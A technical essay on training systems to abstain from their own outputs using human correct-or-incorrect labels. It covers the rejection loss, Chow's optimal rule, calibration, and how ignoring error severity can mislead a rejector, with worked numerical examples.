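# Training a Model to Abstain from Human Labels of Whether Its Outputs Are Correct

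## How correct-or-incorrect labels can train a model to abstain

Selective prediction, also called learning with a reject option or abstention, is the study of machine learning systems that may withhold an output. It matters most where a wrong output does far more harm than no output. The consequences of abstaining are usually tolerable in two examples from *Learning with Rejection*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri: a diagnostic system that abstains may lead to an extra medical test, and a telephone system that abstains passes the caller to a human representative.

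To abstain well, a system needs to estimate which of its outputs are likely to be wrong. People can provide the data for this estimate by labeling the model's outputs correct or incorrect, without writing the right answers themselves. The system then learns from these labels when to withhold an output.

The main worked example is *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2024), where the task is to rewrite a sentence from an encyclopedia article so that it makes sense on its own. The predictor, f, is a model that produces an output f(x) for an input x. It is fixed, meaning that it is no longer being trained. The rejector, r, is a function that takes the input and the output and returns a number. The system releases f(x) if the number is positive and abstains otherwise. A correctness label is a person's yes-or-no judgement of whether a particular output of the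 predictor is acceptable. A reference answer, by contrast, is a right answer that somebody supplied for the input, regardless of the predictor's output.

Coverage and precision describe how well such a system performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it releases an output, and precision is the share of released outputs that are correct. A system that receives 1,000 inputs and releases 800 outputs, 760 of them correct, has a coverage of 80% and a precision of 95%. Raising one usually lowers the other, because the simplest way to raise precision is to release only the outputs most likely to be correct. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a system is inadequate for practical use if it answers nearly everything at low accuracy or hardly anything at high accuracy.

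The predictor's accuracy limits the coverage a rejector can reach at a given precision. Mohri and colleagues labelled 2,000 outputs and judged about 89% of them correct. Out of every 1,000 such outputs, a perfect rejector with a 95% precision target could release all 890 correct ones and about 47 wrong ones, for a coverage of just under 94%.

### A threshold on the model's own score

The most common rejector involves no training at all. A language model assigns a probability to the text it generates, and one can treat that probability as a confidence score s. The MaxProb method releases the output when the score exceeds some threshold θ:

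r(x) = s(x, f(x)) − θ

Correctness labels are used here only to choose the threshold θ. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) still uses this approach. It takes any uncertainty score, estimates the error rate at each threshold on a calibration set, and selects the most permissive threshold whose upper confidence bound on the error rate meets the target.

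The score often only needs to rank the examples accurately, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, and does not have to be a true probability. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.99 to outputs that are right 90% of the time and 0.95 to outputs that are right 80% of the time. Both scores are too high, but their order is correct, so raising θ compensates for this. Changing θ cannot correct a score that ranks many wrong outputs above right ones.

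Imperfect predictors produce such scores. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) give an example with two overlapping classes. Near the overlap, a hypothetical classifier overstates the probability of one class and understates that of the other. A single threshold therefore accepts doubtful items in the first class and rejects sound items in the second. Raising it rejects more of the doubtful items, but also more of the sound ones. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested this on 10,944 pixels of farmland imagery in five classes. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, it gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the test data, where five adjustable thresholds could hardly have done worse than one, so the two-class example is the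 better argument for separate thresholds.

Cortes and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which the inputs lie on a line. The best available predictor labels everything to the right of a point θ positive and everything to the left negative, and uses distance from θ as its confidence. Beyond a second point, far to the left of θ, its predictions are no better than chance. Those inputs should be rejected, but they have high confidence because they are far from θ. Rejecting inputs with low confidence instead removes a band around θ, where the predictor does well. Cortes and colleagues concluded that one should choose the rejector from its own family of functions, so that it can depend on the input in ways the predictor's confidence does not.

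How much this matters in practice depends on the predictor. The Mohri study used mT5 XXL, a text-to-text model from 2020. With a target of 95% precision, MaxProb reached 94.2% and covered only 40.5% of inputs, when the highest possible coverage was nearly 94%. It withheld roughly 500 of every 890 good rewrites. MaxProb was a much stronger baseline on two image-classification tasks. Mohri and colleagues thought the small image classifiers were probably better calibrated than a large language model, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

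That result comes from a model that is now outdated, but later work gives reasons to expect the problem to persist. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how, in text generation, a model also spreads its probability over many possible completions. An output can then have a low score merely because there were several good ways to phrase it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) identifies confident errors, where the model is wrong but certain, as the most dangerous failure of scores based on a model's own uncertainty. Asking the model to state its confidence in words does not reliably solve the problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that such statements are often overconfident and that raw confidence can become unreliable when the questions come from a new domain.

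### Why reference answers often cannot supply the signal

If the predictor's own score is a poor guide, the obvious alternative is to learn from its actual mistakes. For some tasks, these can be identified automatically. In their image experiments, Mohri and colleagues labeled each prediction correct or incorrect by comparing it with the image's one true class.

*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) introduced the sentence-rewriting task of the same name. It defined a rewrite as valid if a reader can interpret the new sentence with no surrounding text and the sentence has the same truth-conditional meaning as the original did in context. One of its examples, from an article on Croatian football, begins "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". A valid rewrite replaces "Their" with the team's name and specifies that the final was the FIFA World Cup final.

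Many rewrites of the same sentence can satisfy both conditions. For a line about a television baking contest, one annotator correctly put in the programme's full name, and another, also correctly, put in the name and added that it was a reality competition series. Mohri and colleagues note that putting a correct rewrite into the passive voice gives another correct rewrite. The set of correct outputs therefore grows quickly, and no annotator can be expected to list them all, so the training data contain only one reference per sentence.

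Choi and colleagues' figures show that treating every mismatch as an error would mark most good rewrites as wrong. They had five human rewrites of each test sentence and checked whether one of them matched any of the others, which served as references, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. On sentences that every reference had edited, it matched in only 28% of cases. Yet when two of the researchers read a sample of 100 sentences, they judged 78.5% of the human rewrites correct. The samples differ, so the two figures can't be subtracted, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to sampling.

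Worse, matching against references can reverse a comparison between a model and people. The largest model that Choi and colleagues trained, T5-11B, matched a reference in 32% of those test cases, more often than people did. Expert readers judged 67.5% of the model's outputs correct, a lower share than for people. The researchers attribute the model's higher match rate to its fewer and shorter edits. Copying the original sentence unchanged matched a reference in 36% of all test cases, since some sentences need no editing. A rejector trained on match or mismatch would thus learn, in part, to favour rewrites that change little. A mismatch does not prove that an output is wrong, though a match is fair evidence that it is right.

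One could loosen the test by accepting any output sufficiently similar to the reference. Mohri and colleagues note that the similarity measure may be hard to specify and may itself require expert annotation. If experts are needed anyway, it is simpler to ask them whether each output is correct.

Many recent studies instead use another language model to judge whether answers are correct. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026), for example, has an automatic judge compare each answer with the reference under three differently worded prompts and keeps only the answers on which all three verdicts agree. This works much better than string matching for short factual answers, though some of the same bias remains. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found hand labelling infeasible at the scale it needed and checked GPT-5 mini as a judge against human labels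 on 1,853 answers. The judge accepted fewer than 1% of the answers that people had marked incorrect, but it rejected 8.5% of those they had marked correct, typically because the answers were hedged or incompletely phrased. A rejector trained on these labels may learn to withhold carefully worded correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

### The rejection loss

To train a rejector, one has to say what counts as a good decision. The rejection loss does this by putting a price on each outcome. Releasing a wrong output costs 1. Abstaining costs c, a number between 0 and 1 called the rejection cost, whether or not the withheld output was right. Releasing a correct output costs nothing. With 1[·] standing for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not, the loss is

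L(f, r, x, y) = 1[f(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x, f(x)) > 0] + c · 1[r(x, f(x)) ≤ 0]

where y is the reference answer. The rejection cost works as an exchange rate. At c = 0.05, one released error is as bad as twenty abstentions. A higher c makes silence dearer, so coverage rises and precision tends to fall.

Cortes and colleagues used a loss of this form to train the predictor and the rejector together. Hendrickx and colleagues describe an advantage of joint training. If the procedure can identify the examples the rejector will turn away, the predictor doesn't have to learn to handle them. But joint training also requires a correct-or-incorrect label for every output that any candidate predictor might produce during training. In a two-class problem, the true class determines all of these labels, but in sentence rewriting, a candidate predictor may produce a sentence that nobody has seen, and we can't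 tell from the reference whether it is acceptable.

Fixing the predictor removes the difficulty. Each input now has just one output, and the only open question about it is whether it is acceptable. Call the answer a, with a = +1 for yes and a = −1 for no. In the formula above, the reference answer y appears in one place only, the test of whether f(x) is wrong. Mohri and colleagues replace that test with the label:

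ℓ(r, x, a) = 1[a = −1] · 1[r(x) > 0] + c · 1[r(x) ≤ 0]

They write r(x) for short, because with f fixed the input determines the output. This second loss does not use a reference answer, so once a person has judged the output, knowing the ideal rewrite would not change the loss of any decision. However, the loss assigns the same penalty to every error, from a clumsy omission to a reversed meaning. The labels also describe only one predictor's outputs, so another predictor would need its own labels.

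### The best rule for releasing an output

The loss leads directly to a rule. Let η(x) be the probability of correctness, the chance that the output f(x) is correct given the input and the output. If the system releases the output, it pays 1 with probability 1 − η(x) and 0 otherwise, so its expected loss is 1 − η(x). If it abstains, it pays c for certain. Releasing is the better choice when

1 − η(x) < c, that is, when η(x) > 1 − c.

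When the two sides are equal, either choice has the same expected loss, and Mohri and colleagues abstain by convention. The overall expected loss is an average over inputs, and the decision on one input does not affect the loss from a decision on another. A rejector that chooses the option with the lower expected loss on every input therefore has the lowest possible expected loss overall.

If c = 0.05, the threshold for releasing an output is a 0.95 chance of being correct. An output with a 0.97 chance has an expected loss of 0.03 if released and 0.05 if withheld, so the system should release it. At a 0.90 chance, the expected loss is 0.10 if released and 0.05 if withheld, so the system should abstain, even though the output is very likely correct. The wrong decision increases the expected loss by the distance from the threshold, which is 0.02 for withholding at 0.97 and 0.05 for releasing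 at 0.90. Mistakes close to the threshold therefore add little loss, which helps when η has to be estimated from limited data.

The threshold of 1 − c applies to each output separately, so the precision of the released set will usually be higher than 1 − c. If half the outputs have a 0.97 probability of being correct and the other half have a 0.90 probability, the rule releases only the first half, and precision is 97% with 50% coverage.

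The same arithmetic shows why an overall accuracy figure is of little use for deciding when to abstain. Suppose someone knew only that 89% of a model's outputs were right and couldn't tell which were more likely to be right. Then η would be 0.89 for every input, and the best policy would be to withhold every output if c were below 0.11 and release every output if c were above 0.11. A rejector is useful only if it can separate inputs with a high η from inputs with a low one.

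For two-class problems, Cortes and colleagues kept the abstention penalty c below one half, because a random guess between two classes is wrong only half the time, and abstaining at a higher penalty would never be better than guessing. When the output is free text, such as a rewrite, a random guess is almost certain to be wrong, so Mohri and colleagues allow any c from 0 to 1.

The underlying rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who treated the reading of printed characters by machine as a problem of statistical decision while at the Burroughs Corporation. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow minimised the expected cost of the system's decisions and, as an alternative, the error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then described the optimum rejection rule and the general relation between errors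 and rejections. As Fumera and colleagues state it, Chow's rule rejects an item when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold T. For a classifier that always picks the most likely class, that probability is the chance of being right, so T corresponds to 1 − c.

Developers can set a target error rate or coverage instead of a rejection cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares three formulations: setting a rejection cost, maximizing coverage at a guaranteed error rate, and minimizing errors at a guaranteed coverage. It proves that all three lead to the same prediction strategy. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the main study, also starts from a required coverage and states that some rejection cost corresponds to it.

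Chow's result holds when the class probabilities are exactly known, and Fumera and colleagues' example shows how it can fail when they are not. In the fixed-predictor version, η(x) is the probability that the given predictor is correct on input x, so the rule is optimal even if the predictor is poor or its score is misleading. Applying the rule instead requires a good estimate of η(x), and the predictor's score is only one possible source of information for that estimate.

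### Two uses for the labels

Correctness labels are well suited to estimating η(x), the probability that the model's output for input x is correct. A single label reveals little, since an output marked correct may have had a 0.97 or a 0.55 chance of being correct. But across many inputs, a learning procedure can learn which features the failures share, such as a pronoun with two plausible antecedents, and assign a lower probability to new inputs with those features.

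One way to use the labels is to train a separate rejector and leave the predictor unchanged. Mohri and colleagues fine-tuned a second text model on the inputs, outputs and labels, using a smooth substitute for the rejection loss because the loss itself is too hard to minimise directly. The detectors in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* instead use the predictor's internal activations to estimate the probability that its answer is correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained one language model to predict the correctness of many others. That model outperformed models trained to predict their own correctness, as well as the self-reported confidence of much larger models.

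The labels can also train the answering model, so that its stated confidence, or its choice to answer or abstain, reflects how often it has been right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning taught models to express useful probability estimates in words. Because this training changes the answering model, its outputs may then differ from the ones people judged.

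## What a yes-or-no label leaves out

When a person marks an output wrong, the label does not record the right output or how much harm the wrong one would do. Not having the right output matters a great deal for improving the predictor, but much less for training a rejector. Not knowing the severity is more serious because it can make a rejector release outputs it should withhold, and more labels of the same kind do not correct this.

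### The missing right answer

Information theory measures the content of a label in bits, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If a share p of outputs is wrong, a correctness label carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At the 11% error rate that Mohri and colleagues found among their 2,000 rewrites, this comes to 0.50 bits. At a 1% error rate it is only 0.08, because nearly every label is a "yes" that one could have guessed. A label that names one of ten equally likely classes carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits.

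That comparison overstates the gap, because the predictor's output already contains most of what the class label would reveal. Suppose a ten-class predictor is wrong 11% of the time. Given its output, at most 0.85 bits of uncertainty about the true class remain: 0.50 for whether the output is right, and 0.11 × log₂ 9, or 0.35, for which of the other nine classes is right when it isn't. The correctness label supplies the 0.50. With two classes it supplies everything, since a "no" to one class means the other is right, but with free text a "no" leaves an endless range of possible right answers.

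A yes-or-no label leaves out the right answer only when the output is wrong. An output marked correct can itself serve as a reference answer, so 2,000 labels at an 11% error rate provide about 1,780 reference answers, all for inputs that the predictor already handles. The predictor has the most to learn from the other 220 inputs, but each of their labels only rules out one output. Retraining the predictor towards right answers would still require 220 corrections from another source.

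A rejector needs only η(x), the probability that the output is correct. Right answers would help it if they gave a better estimate of η(x) from the same number of examples. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, compared two ways of estimating a predictor's expected loss on each input. The first trains a model to predict the observed losses directly. When every error costs 1, the observed losses are simply correctness labels, so this method is open to someone who has nothing else. The second needs the true classes. It estimates the probability p_k(x) of every class k and averages the loss over the classes:

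g(x) = Σ_k loss(f(x), k) · p_k(x)

If every error has a loss of 1, the expected loss is one minus the probability of the class that the predictor chose, and it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Labels that give the true class can then help only indirectly, by teaching the model more about the inputs.

The theoretical argument for using the classes assumes that the input fully determines the class and that every error has a loss of 1. Vasilyev and colleagues show that if the family of models contains the true probabilities, the best class-based estimate has no error. For regression on the losses, they construct a predictor whose expected loss no continuous function of the input can match. The predictor outputs 1 on a "fat Cantor set", which has positive total length but contains no interval, and 0 elsewhere. In a region where the true class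 is always 1, its correct and incorrect outputs are too finely mixed for a continuous function to match its loss.

The counterexample works only if the model estimating the loss is not given the predictor's output, f(x). A model given f(x) would only have to learn that 1 is right in that region and 0 is wrong. The rejector of Mohri and colleagues takes both the input and the output, so the counterexample does not apply to it. The counterexample also does not show that correctness labels lack information, because it has only two classes, so the output and the label together reveal the true class.

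The experiments, which used small photographs in ten classes from the CIFAR-10 dataset, fit the same explanation. In one experiment, the predictor was a small convolutional network (CNN) with an average loss of 1.30. A regression on the CNN's own internal features estimated the observed loss with an average error of 1.09, compared with 0.96 for an estimate from a CNN's class probabilities. Their squared errors were almost identical, at 4.07 and 4.06. In another experiment, a regression on features from EfficientNet, a stronger network, had an average error of 1.49, compared with 0.47 for an estimate from EfficientNet's class probabilities. Much of this difference is probably because EfficientNet's features describe the photograph well but do not include the CNN's answer.

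Inaccurate estimates of the loss led to bad decisions about when to abstain. In the second experiment, abstaining meant passing the photograph to a person and incurring a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, the rejector based on regression had an average loss of 0.28 with the CNN and 0.25 with a better predictor, while passing every photograph to a person would have given an average loss of 0.20. Vasilyev and colleagues report that class probabilities consistently beat regression, but there were exceptions. With the better predictor and a penalty of 2, regression had an average loss of 0.68, compared with 0.88 for class probabilities from the CNN.

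None of these experiments used yes-or-no losses. The first had an average loss of 1.30, but a yes-or-no loss cannot exceed 1. The second used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true class. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate a regression. The CIFAR-10 results therefore probably overstate how much worse a rejector performs when it learns from correctness labels without the true classes.

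Vasilyev and colleagues state their guarantee for the regression method in terms of absolute error, but their proof treats the distance to the observed losses as if it were the distance to the expected loss. The two differ whenever the outcome is uncertain, which matters to anyone who fits a model to yes-or-no labels. If an output has a 10% chance of being wrong, its observed loss is 0 nine times out of ten, so the guess with the smallest average absolute error is 0. Minimising squared error gives the correct expected loss, 0.1.

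### The size of the error

Let m(x) be the severity, the average loss from the output on input x given that it is wrong, and let k be the price of abstaining in the same units. The expected loss from releasing the output is the chance of an error times its severity, so the system should release it when

(1 − η(x)) · m(x) < k, that is, when 1 − η(x) < k / m(x).

If severity is the same everywhere, k/m is a single number, the rejection cost c, and yes-or-no labels are enough. They are also enough if severity varies in a way that is known in advance. For example, a hospital might decide that a wrong drug dose is a hundred times worse than a wrong appointment time and set a separate threshold for each kind of input. In both cases, only η(x) is left to estimate.

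When some errors cause more loss than others, yes-or-no labels can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B, and abstaining incurs a loss of 3. The output on A is wrong 10% of the time, and each error causes a loss of 100. The output on B is wrong 30% of the time, and each error causes a loss of 5. The expected loss from releasing the output is 10 for A and 1.5 for B, so the system should withhold A and release B. A yes-or-no rule with c = 0.2 withholds outputs whose chance of error is above 0.2, so it releases A and withholds B.

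| Rule | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release both | 10 | 1.5 | 5.75 | 100% | 80% |
| Withhold both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% | none released |
| Yes-or-no rule, c = 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 50% | 90% |
| Best rule | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 50% | 70% |

The yes-or-no rule does worse here than having no rejector. When c is below 0.1, the rule abstains on both kinds of input. Between 0.1 and 0.3 it answers only A, and above 0.3 it answers both. The lowest average loss it can reach by changing c is 3, which it gets by never answering.

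Converting the units by dividing the penalty for abstaining by the average severity of an error does not help either. In this example, that average is (0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.4 = 28.75, which gives c = 0.104. This is just above A's 0.1 chance of error, so the rule again releases A and withholds B.

A test based on correctness labels would not reveal the problem. At the same coverage, the yes-or-no rule has a precision of 90% and the best rule has 70%, so a developer comparing the two on precision would choose the worse one. The labels would also be the same if an error on A caused a loss of 5 instead of 100, in which case releasing A would be right, and collecting more labels would not help distinguish the two situations.

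A result in Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection*, gives a limit on the damage. Take a fixed predictor and a rejector that releases an output whenever its estimated expected loss is at most k. The average loss then exceeds the best possible by no more than the average absolute error of those estimates. Li and colleagues prove this for squared error, but the argument works for any loss. If a developer knows η(x) exactly and assumes a constant severity m̄, the estimate on input x is off by

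(1 − η(x)) · |m(x) − m̄|.

In the example, with m̄ = 28.75, this quantity is about 7.1 for both kinds of input. The actual excess is 6.5 − 2.25 = 4.25. Ignoring severity does little harm when the average of this quantity is small compared with k, which happens when errors are rare enough or their severities are similar enough.

### When the output is a number

Researchers have studied the severity of errors most closely in regression, where the output is a number and its distance from the truth measures the size of the error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, by Cheng, Cao and colleagues, penalizes a released prediction by its squared error and an abstention by a fixed amount. The best prediction is then the average of the target among cases with the same input, and the system should abstain when the variance of the target among those cases (the conditional variance) exceeds the penalty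 for abstaining. Suppose a system guesses people's ages from photographs, and the penalty for abstaining is 30. If people who look like the one in the photograph have ages with a standard deviation of 5 years, the variance is 25 and the system should answer. If the standard deviation is 6 years, the variance is 36 and it should abstain.

A fixed predictor's output rarely equals the conditional average. The predictor's expected loss is the variance plus the squared distance between its prediction and that average. If the prediction in the first case is 3 years off the average, the expected loss rises from 25 to 34, and the system should abstain after all. A rejector for a fixed predictor must therefore learn from that predictor's errors, not just from the spread of the targets.

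Cheng and colleagues tested their method on 16,400 face photographs with known ages. With a penalty of 90 for declining to answer, the system declined on 73% of them. Its average squared error was 73 on the photographs it accepted and 162 on those it rejected, which correspond to typical errors of about 8.5 and 12.7 years. Their training loss uses the true age, but with a fixed predictor, the true age would enter the formula only through the squared error. The rejector could therefore be trained on a person's record of the size of each error, without the true ages.

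Cheng and colleagues trained the predictor alone for the first 40 of 100 passes through the photographs, then trained it together with the rejector. Otherwise, the rejector could learn to refuse everything while the predictor was still poor, and the predictor would then stop receiving useful feedback and never improve.

Li and colleagues show that the difficulty is inherent in training the predictor and rejector jointly. If we add 2√k to the ideal predictor's output wherever the conditional variance is at most k, every prediction has an expected loss of at least k. The rejector then does no worse by withholding them all, which gives an average loss of k. Training can get stuck there because no small change to the predictor makes any output worth releasing.

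Li and colleagues recommend training the predictor in the ordinary way on all the data, then learning the rejector. This is optimal if the candidate predictors include the conditional average, a condition they call weak realizability. The conditional average is then the best prediction on every input, whichever inputs the rejector later withholds. They say that two theorems in Cheng and colleagues' paper need a similar condition, which the paper leaves out, that the candidate predictors and rejectors include the optimal ones.

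Ordinary training can be a poor choice when the family of predictors is too limited. Li and colleagues discuss an earlier example with 35 points and a classifier that must separate two classes with a straight line. The most accurate line classifies 24 points correctly, but the system must hand 20 points to an infallible person to get 34 right overall. Another line classifies only 21 correctly but needs to hand over only 15 to reach the same total. A classifier that can draw curves removes this trade-off. When the condition fails in regression, Li and colleagues bound the excess loss by the average squared distance between the trained predictor and the ideal one, plus the average error in the estimated expected loss. A better rejector can reduce only the second term.

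They also compared yes-or-no labels with measured errors in 32 settings, combining eight public datasets with four penalties for abstaining. In each setting, they trained a neural network as the predictor and then fitted simple rejectors to its internal features. They trained one rejector on a yes-or-no label for whether the squared error exceeded the penalty, and another to predict the squared error itself. The yes-or-no rejector had the lower average loss in 17 settings, the higher in 14, and tied in one.

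So measuring the errors brought no clear benefit, even though the yes-or-no rejector was estimating the wrong thing. It estimated whether the loss would probably exceed the penalty for abstaining, so it would accept the output for input A, which is fine nine times out of ten. But squared errors are a noisy target, and a few large ones can distort a simple model. The rejector trained on yes-or-no labels did worse than abstaining every time in 18 of the 32 settings, and the one trained on squared errors did so in 20.

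A more flexible rejector, which averages the measured losses of similar examples, had the lowest loss in all 32 settings, but a later comparison did not reproduce that advantage. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, with abstention assigned a loss of 1, Li and colleagues reported an average loss of 0.69 for this method. Vasilyev and colleagues reported 1.03, slightly worse than always abstaining, though the two studies divided the data differently. Vasilyev and colleagues also paired one neural predictor with several rejectors trained on measured losses. With the same data and abstention loss, a linear rejector had an average loss of 1.06 and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had 0.80, so the choice of model matters when learning from measured losses. Neither study trained the same flexible rejector on both kinds of label, which would be the most informative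 comparison.

### How many labels a measurement is worth

Dividing a measured quantity into two categories, called dichotomisation, discards information. One can calculate how much in a simple case where the errors follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and a known standard deviation σ, and people mark an output wrong when its error exceeds a tolerance t.

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. In large samples, the variance of the best estimate is one divided by the total information. A measured error has information 1/σ² about μ. For a yes-or-no label, let z = (t − μ)/σ, so that the chance of a "wrong" label is p = 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A small change in μ changes p at the rate φ(z)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The information in a yes-or-no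 observation is the square of that rate divided by p(1 − p):

φ(z)² / (σ² p(1 − p))

Dividing by 1/σ² gives the efficiency of the label relative to the measurement:

φ(z)² / (p(1 − p))

If the tolerance is at the median, so that half the outputs fail, the efficiency is 0.64. If 10% fail, the efficiency is 0.34, and it takes about three labels to match one measurement. If only 1% fail, it takes about 14. At an 11% failure rate, 2,000 yes-or-no labels locate the mean about as precisely as 720 measured errors.

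A developer can make up that loss by collecting more labels. If the standard deviation is also unknown, more labels at the same tolerance are not enough. Suppose 10% of errors exceed 10 units. They could have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 7.8, or a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.9. The average squared error is 61 in the first case and 40 in the second. If abstaining carries a penalty of 50, the system should withhold its output in the first case and release it in the second, but labels at this tolerance can't distinguish the two cases. Labels at a second tolerance of 5 units would distinguish them, because 26% of errors exceed 5 units in the first case and 50% do in the second.

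The calculation favours measurements partly because it assumes that errors are normally distributed. If large errors are more common than the normal curve implies, an estimate based on the mean and standard deviation will understate how often outputs fail badly. Yes-or-no labels count those failures directly, without assuming a distribution, which is an advantage when all that matters is how often the error exceeds one fixed tolerance.

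### Ways to recover severity

The remedy that adds the least work is to ask about severity only when the output is wrong. Correct outputs have a loss of zero, so they don't need a severity judgement. With 2,000 outputs and an 11% error rate, people make 220 extra judgements. If each takes three times as long as a yes-or-no judgement, together they take as long as 660 more correctness labels. Those 660 labels would narrow the uncertainty in an overall error rate by only about 13%, and they would provide no information about severity.

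Severity also fits easily into training. In the rejection loss, the penalty of 1 for releasing a wrong output becomes its severity m, and the rejection cost becomes k:

ℓ(r, x, a, m) = m · 1[a = −1] · 1[r(x) > 0] + k · 1[r(x) ≤ 0]

If each error is weighted by its loss, an error with a loss of 100 counts twenty times as much as one with a loss of 5. The average penalty for releasing an output on x is then (1 − η(x)) · m(x), where η(x) is the probability that the output is correct and m(x) is the average loss when it is wrong. This is the expected loss, so the developer does not need a separate model of severity.

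The weakness of this remedy is that there are few errors to learn from. Suppose severities have a standard deviation equal to their mean. With 220 errors, the standard error of the average severity is about 7% of that average. If the errors are spread equally over ten kinds of input, each kind has only 22, and its standard error rises to 21% of its average. Rare catastrophes are even harder to learn about. If one error in a hundred is catastrophic, a sample of 220 errors has an 11% chance of containing none. A developer who already knows which kinds of input could lead to a catastrophe should set a high severity for them by hand instead of waiting for an example.

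People who find it hard to give an exact number can sort wrong outputs into bands. This amounts to using several tolerances at once, and it narrows down the expected loss through a general identity for losses that are never negative:

expected loss = ∫ P(loss > t) dt, from t = 0 to the largest possible loss

In the example with A and B, suppose losses run from 0 to 100 and people report whether each loss exceeds tolerances of 0, 5 and 50. A's loss has a 10% chance of exceeding each tolerance, so its expected loss is at least 5 × 0.1 + 45 × 0.1 = 5. B's loss has a 30% chance of exceeding 0 and no chance of exceeding 5, so its expected loss is at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. Abstaining carries a loss of 3, so the system should withhold A and release B. With tolerances at 0 and 5 only, A's expected loss could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10, which doesn't settle whether to withhold it. The tolerances therefore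 need to separate losses that would call for different decisions.

Grading every output, including the acceptable ones, provides even more information because it distinguishes a comfortable pass from a narrow one, but it also takes the most work. By the efficiency formula, a graded label at an 11% failure rate provides as much information as about 2.8 yes-or-no labels, so grading is more efficient if each grade takes less than about 2.8 times as long to collect. This assumes that the grades are accurate. If the random error in a grader's numbers has a standard deviation above about 1.3σ, a reliable yes-or-no label provides more information about the mean.

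Exam grading can be fast when the criteria are detailed. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) describes how 16 teaching assistants marked 459 exams, each with 46 parts, in about 80 hours, or around 14 seconds per part. Their rubric fixed the points for each element of an answer. For each question, the instructor and the assistant marked roughly the first twenty solutions together, and a log kept the treatment of unusual answers consistent. Because only one assistant marked each part, the study doesn't measure how often two people would have given the same points.

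A developer can also turn graded labels into yes-or-no labels later. To decide which parts a person should check, Cvengros and Kortemeyer set an adjustable threshold on a language model's partial-credit scores and treated everything below it as suspect. A developer who has stored only "correct" or "incorrect" cannot change the threshold afterwards.

Severity can also enter at the stage where the developer sets the threshold. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, use conformal risk control, a method that chooses a threshold from labelled examples and guarantees a limit on the average loss for new inputs. The guarantee requires the new inputs to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. For a limit α and n labelled examples, the method selects the lowest confidence threshold at which the average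 loss on those examples is at most

α − (1 − α)/n.

With yes-or-no losses and α = 0.10, the system may release at most 19 wrong outputs among n = 200 examples. Gu and colleagues prove that the same rule works for graded losses between 0 and 1. The total loss on those examples must then be at most 19.1, which would allow 38 errors with a loss of 0.5 each.

The guarantee counts each abstention as zero loss and averages over all inputs. If α is 0.02 and the system answers 40% of the time, the average loss among released outputs could be as high as 0.05. The method also needs a maximum possible loss, because it divides every loss by that maximum. Suppose losses run from 0 to 100 and the developer wants an average of at most 1, so α is 0.01. With 200 examples, the losses on released outputs can total only slightly more than the loss from one worst-case error. With fewer than 99 examples, the system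 abstains on everything.

Calibrating with graded losses changes the threshold but not the order in which the system ranks its outputs. Suppose the rejector still ranks A above B, and the developer wants an average loss of at most 2 on the 100-point scale. Releasing A alone gives an average loss of 5 over all inputs, so the system has to withhold both A and B. Releasing B alone would meet the limit with an average loss of 0.75, but any threshold that releases B also releases A.

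Gu and colleagues give a condition for detecting this. Graded correctness is 1 minus the loss, and abstention raises its average over released outputs only if it has a positive covariance with being released. In the example, graded correctness averages 0.90 on A, 0.985 on B, and 0.9425 overall. Releasing only A lowers the average to 0.90, even though it raises precision on yes-or-no labels from 80% to 90%. A small sample with severity labels can therefore expose a bad ranking that looks good on correctness labels. Gu and colleagues tested their method only on tasks with yes-or-no correctness, so its performance with graded losses is still unknown.

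### When plain labels are the better choice

Yes-or-no labels are the right choice when the requirement is yes-or-no. If a customer has asked for 95% of released rewrites to be acceptable, the severity of errors doesn't affect whether the system meets the target. These labels are also sufficient when a developer can assign severities by kind of input. In the example, A's 10% chance of error is above its threshold of 3/100 = 0.03, and B's 30% chance is below its threshold of 3/5 = 0.6, so the system withholds A and releases B without needing severity labels.

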